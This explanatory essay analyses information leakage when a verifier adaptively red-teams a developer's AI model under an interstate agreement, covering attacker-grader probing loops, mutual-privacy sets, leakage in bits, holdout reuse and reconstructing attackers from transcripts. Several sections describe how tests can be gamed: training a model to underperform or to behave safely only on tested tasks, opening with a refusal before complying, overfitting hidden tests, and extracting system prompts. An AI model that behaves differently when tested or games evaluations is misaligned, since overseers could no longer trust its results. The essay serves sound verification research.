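# Information leakage in adaptive probing between a verifier and an AI developer

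## What is adaptive probing, and what does each side want to keep secret?

Adaptive probing means testing an AI model by choosing each input, or probe, based on the model's earlier answers. A verifier can use it to check a claim that a developer has made about a model under an agreement. Where the parties are states, "developer" covers both the laboratory that built the model and the government behind it. The agreed scope is the set of properties that the two sides have agreed the verifier may learn about.

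Such a test can reveal information to both sides even when neither breaks a rule. A developer who can read the probes learns how the verifier attacks, and can train the model to resist those specific attacks while leaving it as weak as before against others. The verifier sees the model's answers, which can reveal more than the agreement covers, including the model's other capabilities, the text it was trained on, and the standing instructions it runs under.

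Companies and outside evaluators face this problem even when they cooperate. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, describes the usual choice in its announcement *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Either the company hands over its model and risks its intellectual property, or the evaluator hands over its questions and risks revealing the test to the company being tested. Between rival states, the stakes are higher and there is less evidence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, noted that external evaluations relied almost entirely on trust that developers were not acting as adversaries. Most of what researchers know about adaptive probing therefore comes from cooperative partners, and much of it from small models.

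Suppose two states, A and B, have signed an agreement on AI. State B claims that one of its models refuses a defined class of harmful requests, such as requests for help attacking power grids. State A's verifier may send the model 2,000 probes to check the claim. The verifier then reports a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

### One session, step by step

State A's staff use an AI model, called the attacker model, to write the 2,000 probes. The session runs as a loop.

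1. The verifier gives the attacker model its instructions: the class of requests under test, the approaches to try, and perhaps some background on the tested model.
2. The attacker model writes a probe and sends it to State B's model.
3. State B's model answers. It may refuse, comply, or give part of what the probe asked for.
4. A grader, usually a third AI model with a written grading rule, scores the answer.
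5. The attacker model takes in the answer and the score and revises its approach. It may press on where it got half an answer, or drop a line that met a flat refusal.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the 2,000 probes run out or the verifier has seen enough. The verifier then turns the scores into its verdict. The transcript is the full ordered record of probes and answers.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source testing tool, has the same three roles under other names: an auditor, a target and a judge. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction", and the auditor builds a scene around it, sends messages, invents tools for the target and makes up their results. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. Petri differs from the loop above in that its judge scores the whole transcript after the conversation ends, on 36 default dimensions. In Petri's first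 trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions with five different auditors against each of 14 models, or 555 conversations per model. At four probes per conversation, that is more than 2,000 probes per model, so State A's allowance is modest. According to Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

Rollbacks matter for secrecy because a transcript that includes them contains the failed attempts as well as the successful ones. Whoever holds it can see which attack the attacker model tried first, what led it to abandon that attack, and what it tried next.

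### Why not a fixed list?

State A could instead write 2,000 questions in advance, send them all and count the refusals. The verifier can then put the same questions to every model and repeat the test later, and a neutral party can read the list beforehand to check that it stays within the agreed scope. Sending the questions also reveals only the list itself, because the answer to one question doesn't affect the next.

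A fixed list of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that testing a defence this way is flawed, and that evaluators need attackers who adapt to the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the difference for a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded in 21.7 per cent of cases on average, and the best adaptive attack in 41.8 per cent. On Llama-3.1-8B, also small, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The researchers tested 40 cases that they had chosen for being vulnerable, so the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is more informative than the success rates.

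*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a difference in the same direction on much larger models. Attacks that only repackaged a fixed request had largely stopped working, but adaptive attacks still succeeded.

A drawback of adaptive probing is that the result depends on the attacker as well as the target. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri on coding tasks and changed only the background material that the auditor received. They measured reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to "complete" an impossible task. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average reward hacking score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale when the auditor could read records of the target's earlier behaviour. Most of this increase also appeared when the auditor had no records and only the abstract of a related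 benchmark. In another pairing, giving the auditor a sample codebase lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. They found no consistent effect on the other two behaviours they measured, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions.

State B can therefore object to a "fail" by arguing that another attacker model with other instructions would have found less. State A also has good reason to hide those instructions, since a paragraph of background can decide how much the test finds.

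Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for a test between states: it must run on the right model, keep both sides' sensitive information safe, and measure the property in question. Adaptive probing is an attempt to meet the third condition, but it makes the sensitive information harder to protect.

### What each side guards

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) list what each side of an evaluation has reason to hide. They had companies in mind, but most of the list also applies to states.

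State A wants, first of all, to keep its probes secret. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a developer who knew them could train the model to underperform on the tested tasks, which would hide a capability, or to behave safely only on those tasks. Test questions that pass through a company's servers can also end up in later training data by accident. Bucknall and colleagues report that the makers of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning benchmark, feared such leakage, so they tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

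The search strategy, the attacker model's method for generating the next attempt after a refusal, is more valuable than any single probe. A developer who knew it could anticipate probes that nobody has written yet.

The grading rule also needs protection, because if State B knew that the grader looks for an explicit refusal, it could train the model to open with one and then comply. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. Gaming a test is easier for an AI developer than it was for Volkswagen, since the developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, which is about audits of cooperating companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also want auditors to set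 their own criteria and protect them against gaming.

Probes can also reveal classified knowledge. To test whether a model would help with an attack on a power grid, a probe may have to contain something true about the weak points of grids, and the grader must be able to recognise a correct answer. *AViD Workshop 2026*, summarising a talk by Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, says that auditors should not have to show developers private evaluations that use sensitive or even classified data. Leaking such knowledge would harm State A even if it never tested another model.

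Some would prefer to let the developer observe the test. After an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues quote this remark and agree that developers often know best how to test their own models, but they would rather give evaluators deeper access than let developers see the test. The case for letting the developer observe is even weaker between States A and B, because it depends on the developer wanting the test to succeed.

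State B's most obvious secret is the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has them has the model. The architecture, the model's internal layout, is valuable because it saves computing power. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress, which includes improvements in architecture, halves the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Training data is expensive to assemble and may contain private user data or copyrighted text. Details of the safeguards would help anyone trying to get around them. State B will also want to hide the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of every conversation.

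Their inventory omits capabilities outside the agreed scope, perhaps because a company usually likes to advertise what its model can do, though a state may not. If a probe about power grids happens to draw out an answer that shows unusual skill at breaking codes, State A learns something about State B's strength that State B had not agreed to reveal.

### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues also express the conflict in set notation, where $M$ is the model owner (here State B) and $E$ is the evaluator (here State A's verifier).

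- $I_M$ and $I_E$ are the sets of information that each of them has. The two may overlap.
- $P_M \subset I_M$ is the owner's private set, the part that it wants to keep from the evaluator. Keeping it private means that $P_M \cap I_E = \emptyset$. The evaluator's private set $P_E \subset I_E$ works the same way in reverse.
- $R_E \subset I_M$ is the evaluator's required set: what it may demand from the owner in order to carry out the evaluation. $R_M \subset I_E$ is what the owner may demand from the evaluator.

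A privacy problem exists if $P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset$ or $P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$, and a mutual privacy problem exists if both hold. Since $R_E$ lies inside $I_M$, the set $P_M \cap R_E$ contains what the developer guards and the verifier needs. The paper's explanation of this set swaps the two parties, but only this reading fits the definitions. "Information" here includes facts, know-how, access to models and datasets, and assurances that something is true.

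In the example, the system prompt belongs to $P_M \cap R_E$. A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, so an add-on to the third version of Petri runs tests with the model's real system prompt and surrounding software, as Anthropic explains. State A would want the same realism, but State B would want to keep the prompt secret.

State A also needs to know which version of the model it is testing, because a pass for one version is weak evidence about the next. The *Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports that attacks succeeded 5.76 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72 per cent against Fable 5 and 8.19 per cent against a later point release. Here the conflict is avoidable, because an arbitrary identification number can mark a version without describing it, provided State A can confirm that the number belongs to the model in use.

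The other intersection, $P_E \cap R_M$, is less straightforward. State B needs assurance that the probes stay within the agreed scope and that State A safeguards whatever it receives, but it doesn't need the probes themselves. If reading the probes is the only way to get that assurance, however, they become part of $R_M$ and the intersection is no longer empty. Bucknall and colleagues make this point about companies, which can end up monitoring evaluators in order to keep them within bounds. This half of the problem therefore depends on the tools available, because a check that both states trusted could give State B its assurance without State B reading the probes.

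The definition is harder to apply to adaptive probing than to a fixed list of probes. The two states can write down the contents of every set before a fixed-list test begins, but in adaptive probing, probe 1,200 does not exist until the answer to probe 1,199 has come back, so no one can inspect it in advance and agree that it is harmless.

The second problem is that information can leak without anyone demanding it. State B's skill at code-breaking is in $P_M$ but not in $R_E$, because State A never asked for it, so by the definition it creates no privacy problem. But after 2,000 answers it may be in $I_E$, which would violate the condition $P_M \cap I_E = \emptyset$. Similarly, State B may be able to work out State A's search strategy from the transcript without asking for it. Two states that negotiate only over what each may demand will miss both leaks. The definition also doesn't measure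 how much information leaks.

### Three ways to host the test

What each side can see depends first of all on where the model runs.

| Arrangement | What the developer can see | What the verifier can see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hosts the model behind an interface | Every probe and every answer, in plain text | The answers, but not the weights, and no proof of which version gave them |
| The verifier receives the weights | Only the verdict, if the verifier shares it | The weights, the architecture and anything the model can do, with no limit on probes |
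| Both send their secrets into a protected environment | The outputs that both sides agreed to release to it | The outputs that both sides agreed to release to it |

Evaluators of proprietary models commonly work under the first arrangement. Some developers promise not to keep records of certain customers' traffic, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. They add that evaluators have little bargaining power because the tests are voluntary and a company that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part. State A would be in a better position if the agreement required State B to allow testing, though a badly drafted requirement could expose State B's model instead.

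The second arrangement exposes the developer's weights instead of the evaluator's benchmark, and developers rarely accept it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no case in which an outside evaluator received the unencrypted weights of a frontier model to protect a benchmark. State B would have to give the model itself to a rival.

The usual candidate for the third arrangement is a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer designed to hide its contents even from the machine's operator. In 2026 Google DeepMind let two outside bodies use one to test a small proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. The pilots did not test adaptive probing, because the partners cooperated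 and the evaluators brought prepared prompt sets. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial between Anthropic and the UK's institute that hid less. The institute's questions stayed private, but Anthropic could read the code that fed them to the model. Scher and Thiergart also consider using a data centre that both states trust not to leak, instead of an enclave.

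The two sides still have to decide what information may leave any such environment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes the strictest rule, under which each party learns only the final result of the evaluation. This is simple enough to arrange with a fixed list of probes. But an attacker model needs each answer before it can write the next probe, so under the strict rule State A would have to put the attacker model inside the environment too, along with its instructions, its grading rule and any classified material they contain.

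## How much information can pass in each direction?

State B learns very little about State A's attacks if only the verdict leaves the test environment, but it may learn nearly everything about them if the whole transcript does. This difference can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of $N$ equally likely possibilities takes $\log_2 N$ bits, which is the number of times $N$ must be halved to reach one. For 1,024 possibilities, that is 10 bits.

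### Measuring a leak

Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026) give the example of a guessing game in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*. A player has to identify one of 25 places, so the uncertainty starts at $\log_2 25$, or 4.64 bits. The player asks whether the place is coastal and hears "no", which supplies 1.47 bits by leaving 9 places, or 3.17 bits of uncertainty. A "yes" would have left 16 places and supplied only 0.64 bits. The question's average yield, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.94 bits.

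This average is the mutual information between the answer and the hidden place. For any secret $S$ and anything $Y$ that the other side observes,

$$I(S;Y) = H(S) - H(S \mid Y),$$

where $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the secret beforehand and $H(S \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Mutual information is zero if $Y$ has nothing to do with $S$. It cannot exceed $H(S)$, because nobody can learn more about a secret than there is to know. Nor can it exceed $\log_2$ of the number of values that $Y$ can take, so a yes-or-no answer never gives more than one bit on average.

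*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) uses this difference to measure how much of a secret has leaked into a transcript. If each answer leaks at most $\ell$ bits on average, an attacker needs at least $H(S)/\ell$ probes to learn the whole secret. At 0.05 bits per answer, a 10-bit secret takes at least 200 probes. But if the model answers a direct question about the secret, one probe is enough.

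### The leak towards the developer

Suppose State A's attacker model follows one of 1,024 strategies, and State B considers them all equally likely. The strategy is then a 10-bit secret. If State B hosts the model and reads the probes, a single probe may fit only one strategy and so reveal all 10 bits.

If State B sees only "pass" or "fail", it learns at most one bit a session on average. Nine such verdicts can distinguish only 512 strategies and ten can distinguish 1,024, so State B needs at least ten sessions to be certain of identifying the right strategy. A third possible verdict, "inconclusive", lowers that minimum to seven, because six three-way verdicts have 729 possible combinations and seven have 2,187.

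State B would find it hard to reach these minimums. Each model it submits would have to pass half of the remaining strategies and fail the other half, and State A would have to keep the same strategy throughout. If State A draws a new strategy for every session, earlier verdicts don't help State B.

The one-bit limit is an average, though, so a single session can exceed it. If only one strategy in 1,024 would fail a particular model, State B can identify that strategy from a "fail" but learns almost nothing from a "pass".

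State B may also settle for being probably right. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, give a bound for this case. With $K$ equally likely possibilities, an accepted error rate of $\varepsilon$ and a leak of at most $I$ bits per observation, the number of observations $N$ satisfies

$$N \geq \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}.$$

For 1,024 strategies, a 1 per cent error rate and one bit a session, the right-hand side is 8.9, so State B needs at least nine sessions. Their headline formula, $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$, is simpler, but it fails when one answer reveals the whole secret. An answer that reveals all 10 bits leaves no error, yet the formula gives a minimum of more than one probe whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1 in 1,024.

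The secret holds less information if State B can guess which strategy State A will use. If State B gives one strategy a 50 per cent chance and spreads the rest evenly over the other 1,023, its uncertainty is about 6 bits instead of 10. State A could lose those four bits before the test begins, for instance by using a public tool such as Petri with its default settings.

### The leak towards the verifier

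In the other direction, the most that State A can receive depends on how much of the answers it sees. If the environment releases only a yes-or-no result for each of the 2,000 probes, State A receives at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, which is about three lines of plain text.

Full answers can carry far more information. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 131,072 ($2^{17}$) tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits. A 500-token answer then carries at most 8,500 bits, and 2,000 such answers carry at most 17 million bits, or about 2.1 megabytes.

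These ceilings apply to every attack, and sometimes they are enough to rule one out. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes up 200 gigabytes, about 94,000 times as much as the answers can hold, so State A cannot copy those weights out of one session's text.

However, the ceilings are misleading in both directions as a guide to harm. 17 million bits is far too high an estimate of what leaks, because most token sequences are gibberish and ordinary prose is predictable. Most of the remaining information isn't secret either. If State A asks about power grids, for example, the answers will mostly be refusals and textbook facts.

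On the other hand, even 2,000 bits can be enough to do harm. Whether State B's model can break a certain cipher is a single bit, and State B may care more about that bit than about everything else in the transcript. Longer secrets can also fit into a small part of the allowance. A system prompt of 1,000 tokens takes up at most 17,000 bits, so the model could reveal it in two answers.

Mutual information corrects the first error because it counts only the bits that bear on a named secret. It still gives every bit the same weight, so the second error remains. Two states that wanted to use it in an agreement would have to name their secrets and say which matter most, and naming a secret may reveal part of it.

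The leak is also hard to measure. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated it for seven models from 2024 and 2025, several of them small, by training a small language model to predict from an answer whether the attack had succeeded. This method gives a lower bound, so the true leak may be larger. The attacks tried to extract a system prompt, get around a model's refusals, or recover text that a model had been trained to forget.

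The attacker needed about 1,000 probes to succeed when it saw only the text of the answers. It needed about 100 when it also saw the model's token probabilities, and a few dozen when it could see the model's written reasoning. State A's allowance of 2,000 probes would have covered all three cases. For system prompts, Kaneko and Baldwin counted an attack as successful if the recovered text closely matched the original, with a score of at least 0.80 on a standard measure of overlap.

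### What adaptivity adds

Suppose State B's model answers questions about power grids up to some level of detail and refuses beyond it, and that the cut-off could lie at any of 1,024 points. An adaptive verifier tests the middle of the range, then the middle of whichever half contains the cut-off, and so on, finding it in 10 probes. A verifier with a fixed list needs a probe between every two neighbouring points, or 1,023 probes. Both learn 10 bits, but the adaptive verifier learns one bit per probe, while the fixed list averages about a hundredth of a bit.

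Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments are consistent with this. With adaptive attacks, doubling the leak roughly halved the number of probes needed. An exponent of −1 means exact inverse proportion, and their estimates for the seven models ranged from −1.03 to −0.97. With attacks that only rephrased a request and ignored the model's answers, the exponents ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so a larger leak hardly helped. They report that no adaptive result differed significantly from −1, although one of their tests on DeepSeek-R1 fell below the usual significance threshold ($p = 0.039$).

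Dutta and colleagues turn the idea into a formal account of adaptive attack as a learning process. The attacker doesn't know certain facts about the target, such as which of its filters fail under pressure. They write these facts as a hidden variable $\Xi$. The attacker starts with a probability for each possible value of $\Xi$. After each answer it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The evidence may include refusals, error messages and response times as well as the text. In simplified form, the attacker then chooses the probe $a$ that maximises

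$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid a) + \lambda \, I(\Xi; Z \mid a),$$

within a limit on the total length of its probes. Here $Z$ is whatever the attacker observes in return, and $\lambda$ sets how much it values learning compared with immediate success.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a probe that has a 10 per cent chance of success but would reveal nothing about the filters scores 0.10, while one that has a 2 per cent chance but would reveal one bit about them scores 0.12. The attacker sends the second probe, expecting it to fail, and uses the answer to choose a better one.

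State B has reason to object to the formula's second term, because it rewards the attacker model for learning about State B's safeguards whether or not the agreement covers them. A verifier could leave the term out, but the probes would be less efficient and the verdict less reliable for the same allowance.

Dutta and colleagues also describe the defender, who chooses a design that stays useful to ordinary users while limiting the chance of a harmful outcome, the information leaked about $\Xi$, and the cost against the best possible attacker. Dutta and colleagues suggest reporting leakage per 1,000 tokens of probes. If State A's probes totaled 200,000 tokens, a cap of 0.05 bits per 1,000 tokens would limit leakage to 10 bits for the session.

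This account is theoretical, and Dutta and colleagues tested no attacks or defences. They acknowledge that the information terms are difficult to estimate in real systems and that the choice of $\Xi$ is up to whoever builds the model. Their experiments used harmless guessing games, in which seven leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, steadily narrowed the possibilities but asked more questions than an optimal planner. An attacker model of that generation would therefore learn less per probe than the theory allows, though newer models may plan better.

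Adaptivity also gives State B more to learn. In the search for the cut-off, the verifier first probes point 512. The model refuses, so the verifier probes 256. The model answers, so the verifier probes 384. By then, anyone watching could guess the method and predict that the fourth probe will be at 320 or 448.

Unlike a fixed list, which reveals only the questions on it, an adaptive session also reveals the rule that produces its questions. Each probe after the first shows how the attacker model responded to a particular history, so the full transcript of a 2,000-probe session contains 1,999 examples of the rule. State B could try to train a model on these examples to imitate the rule.

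State B also influences those examples. If it hosts the model, it can probe the attacker model adaptively by altering an answer and seeing how the next probe changes. Dutta and colleagues analyse only what an attacker learns about its target, but the same analysis works with the roles reversed, where the secret is the verifier's rule and the observation is the next probe.

### When the developer resubmits

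A different leak arises if State B can revise its model after a poor score and submit it again. Suppose the test consists of 1,000 hidden requests, and the model should refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest. State B sees only the share of requests that the model handled correctly, but it may submit as many revised models as it likes.

Each score still reveals something about the hidden answer key. Statisticians study this problem as adaptive data analysis, the reuse of the same data for questions that depend on earlier results. If State B fixes $k$ models in advance and the test has $n$ items, the largest gap between a model's score and its true performance grows roughly as $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$. If State B designs each model using earlier scores, the gap can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 1,000 items and 100 models, these expressions give about 0.07 and 0.32. Both leave out constant factors,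 so only their relative size is meaningful. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.32 could turn a clear fail into a pass.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how the larger error arises. A model that responds at random gets about half of the $n$ items right, but chance usually moves its score up or down by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A developer can collect the random models that happened to score above half and combine them by majority vote. Their small advantages add up, so after $k$ submissions the combined model scores about $\sqrt{k/n}$ above half. On new requests, it still does no better than chance.

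A score on 1,000 items has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most just under 10 bits. The answer key has one yes-or-no entry per item and holds up to 1,000 bits, so a hundred scores fall just short of carrying the whole key. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) cites a classical result that the best strategy recovers such a key for $n$ items with a number of submissions proportional to $n/\log n$, which is not much more than the minimum implied by counting bits.

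Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the effect without a malicious analyst. They generated data with random labels, so no method's true accuracy could exceed 50 per cent. Their simulated analyst used 10,000 held-out records twice, first to help choose 500 promising variables and then to test a classifier built from them. The classifier appeared to be more than 63 per cent accurate on those records.

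### Limiting what the scores reveal

*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews the field's main finding, that limiting the information earlier stages reveal also limits the bias in later ones. Dwork and colleagues prove one version by counting possible histories. If everything State B has seen fits into $b$ bits, at most $2^b$ histories could have shaped its next model, so the chance of a misleading score is at most $2^b$ times what it would be for a model fixed in advance.

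For a model fixed in advance and 1,000 items, the chance that the score is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 4 in a billion. After ten pass-or-fail verdicts, that limit rises by a factor of 1,024, to about 4 in a million. After 28 verdicts it exceeds 1, so it no longer guarantees anything. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) proposes managing this leakage with a budget of mutual information, set in advance according to the size of the data and the amount of bias the analyst can tolerate. Each query uses up some of the budget.

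Dwork and colleagues introduced the reusable holdout, which uses up the budget only when necessary. State A would give State B a practice set from the same source as the hidden test, and a program would compare each new model's scores on the two sets.

1. If the scores are close, the program returns the practice score, which State B could have worked out for itself. State B learns only that the two agree.
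2. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the hidden-test score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
3. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so that State B cannot locate it exactly. In the experiment with random labels, this procedure prevented the false result. The number of queries the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden test, as long as few queries reveal a discrepancy.

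Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, in which teams submit entries repeatedly and watch a public ranking. The organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.05 allows only about 20 improvements. Every other submission returns a score the team already has, so a long series of scores contains few bits. The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far, but that may be all State A needs if State B wants a single model approved.

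The worst-case errors for a test of 1,000 items compare as follows, with natural logarithms and constants left out.

| How State B chooses models and State A reports scores | Growth of the error | 100 models | 10,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models fixed in advance, exact scores | $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$ | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Adaptive models, exact scores | $\sqrt{k/n}$ | 0.32 | no guarantee |
| Adaptive models, scores with added noise | $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ | 0.10 | 0.32 |
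| Adaptive models, the Ladder | $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The missing constants make close comparisons between rows unreliable, but the growth rates are informative. The Ladder's error hardly changes between 100 models and 10,000. In another method, the program answers each query from a small random part of the test. According to *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2023), the extra error from adaptivity stays below the sample's ordinary error as long as the number of queries times the number of possible answers is at most $n$ divided by the size of each part. With 1,000 items, parts of ten items and yes-or-no answers, that allows 50 queries.

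In practice, errors have been much smaller than the worst case. Feldman and colleagues tried to inflate a score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images. With 5,000 queries, the same ratio as 100 queries to 1,000 items, their best attack raised the score by about 3 percentage points. Blum and Hardt also found little inflation in 1,785 real submissions to a machine-learning competition on Kaggle.

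These results give State A only limited reassurance. Feldman and colleagues show that a large number of categories makes this kind of attack harder, and ImageNet has 1,000 categories while a refusal test has only two. They also suggest that a well-intentioned practitioner is unlikely to carry out such an attack by accident, which is reassuring about competitors who want a good classifier. But a state may only want to pass the test.

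A state may also control several laboratories. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. If five laboratories in State B submitted models separately and shared their scores, State A would need about five times as many test items for the same accuracy, so it would do better to count all of State B's submissions together.

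All these guarantees assume a fixed set of items drawn independently from one source, but an attacker model doesn't produce probes this way. If it writes new probes for every submission, State B cannot tune its model to the old ones. But each submission then gets a different test, so State A can no longer be sure that a better score means a better model.

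## What does the developer learn from the attacks, and does training on them work?

If State B hosts the model, it ends the session with all 2,000 probes in plain text and a record of how its model answered each one. It can study this record to predict the verifier's next attacks and train its model on the attacks it contains.

### What a transcript gives away

The probes show State B what State A considers dangerous. If 300 of them concern one type of grid control equipment, State B can infer that State A thinks this equipment is a weak point. The probes also contain patterns specific to the attacker model, such as phrases it often uses and a typical length. State B may recognise those patterns in a later session on a different topic.

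The order of the probes shows what State A expected to work. An attacker model tends to start with the approach it rates most promising, so the opening probes reflect its ratings before any answers could change them.

State B doesn't see the grader's scores, but it can infer some of them from what the attacker model does next. Suppose the attacker model continues a line of questioning whenever an answer names a specific component and drops it whenever an answer stays general. State B can conclude that the grader gives credit for named components, and train its model to avoid naming them while remaining helpful in other ways.

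How long the attacker model persists also matters. If it always abandons an approach after 12 refusals in a row, a model that refuses 12 times but would comply on the thirteenth attempt will pass.

All this is easier when the attacker model follows a recognisable procedure, as strong attacker models do. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. When its task was to extract a secret PIN, GPT-Red learned to search by repeatedly dividing up the possible numbers. On another task, it wrote a short program that sent five versions of an attack five times each and counted the results.

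### Can the developer reconstruct the attacker?

Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, studied how much a defender can work out about an attacker from its attacks alone. They describe an attacker by its knowledge $\mathcal{K}$ (what it believes about the target model), its capability $\mathcal{C}$ (which changes it can make to an input) and its objective $\mathcal{O}$ (what it wants the model to do). Given these, the attacker makes whichever change best serves its objective. SHERLOC, their method, works backwards. It starts from $k$ observed attacks, where $\alpha_i$ is the change that the real attacker made to input $x_i$. For any candidate attacker $A$, meaning one choice of the three components, let $\alpha_A(x_i)$ be the best change that $A$ could make to the same input. SHERLOC looks for the candidate whose attacks lie closest to the real ones, which is the one with the smallest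 total distance

$$D(A) = \lVert \alpha_1 - \alpha_A(x_1) \rVert + \dots + \lVert \alpha_k - \alpha_A(x_k) \rVert.$$

The search may have no unique answer. Choi and colleagues prove that, for linear models, different attackers can produce the same attack. If any two of the three components are fixed, some choice of the third will make the observed attack the best one available. Even a defender who knew the attacker's capability and objective exactly could not work out its beliefs from one attack.

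State B could face the same ambiguity. If State A's probes arrive in French, State B cannot tell from the probes alone whether State A believes the model's safety training is weaker in French, has an attacker model that writes only French, or cares about French-speaking users.

The experiments measured separately how well SHERLOC reproduced the attacker's behaviour and how well it recovered the attacker's true characteristics. With linear models, it reproduced the attacks almost perfectly, but its recovery scores were much worse. On a scale where 0 is no better than the starting guess and 1 is as good as knowing the truth, its score for the attacker's capability fell from 1.00 with two input variables to 0.07 with sixteen, even though SHERLOC had a hint about the form of the attacker's limits.

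Attacks on polynomial models, whose response to a change depends on the input, revealed more about the attacker, because attacks on different inputs supplied different evidence. On synthetic data, SHERLOC recovered the attacker's capability and objective almost completely from these attacks, but the attacker's knowledge remained hard to recover. In tests with twelve input variables, increasing the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 raised the knowledge score only from about 0.47 to 0.50.

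However, a defender may not need to know the attacker's real beliefs. Choi and colleagues trained defences against the reconstructed attackers and compared them with defences trained against the real ones. On a handwriting dataset, the reconstruction of a linear model's attacker captured almost nothing of the attacker's real beliefs, yet training against it gave 95 to 97 per cent of the benefit of training against the real attacker. In their summary, they give a general figure of 90 to 100 per cent, but it ranged from 72 to 105 per cent in the tests that reconstructed the attacker's objective. A comparison defence with the same background information but no observed attacks got only 15 to 20 per cent of the benefit, so most of the benefit came from observing the attacks. The benefit was often small. On the handwriting data, even perfect knowledge of the attacker raised the model's confidence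 in the right answer by only 0.02 to 0.07.

The proof therefore offers State A little reassurance. State B may never learn why the verifier attacks as it does, but it may only need an imitation that produces similar probes for training. It is uncertain how good an imitation State B could build. SHERLOC dealt with simple statistical models and attackers whose general form the defender already knew, and those attackers didn't revise their attacks after seeing answers, whereas an attacker model that writes free text has far more options.

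### How few examples does a patch need?

State B could also skip the reconstruction and train on the attacks. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) showed in *Rapid Response* that this takes little material. They assumed that no defence would stop every jailbreak (an attack that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse) and asked how quickly a developer could block a new one after seeing it.

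Their test used six attack strategies and showed the defender as few as one successful example of each. The best of their five methods worked as follows.

1. A language model summarised the strategy behind the example and wrote imitations of it for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 per strategy.
2. The defender trained an input filter, a separate model that checks each prompt before the main model receives it, on these imitations together with harmless prompts.
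3. The defender set the filter's threshold so that the system refused no more often than before.

The average success rate of new attacks of the same six kinds fell by 99.6 per cent, and that of altered versions the defender had not seen fell by 93.6 per cent. The averages cover GPT-4o and two small open models. Writing more imitations per example greatly improved the defence, which helps State B because imitations are easy to produce.

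The altered attacks were still variants of the six strategies. For example, one strategy hid the request in a cipher, and its altered version used a different cipher. The method also left the main model unchanged, so the model behind the filter is as likely to help as it was before, and State B could remove the filter after the test. A 2,000-probe transcript might also contain far more than six examples.

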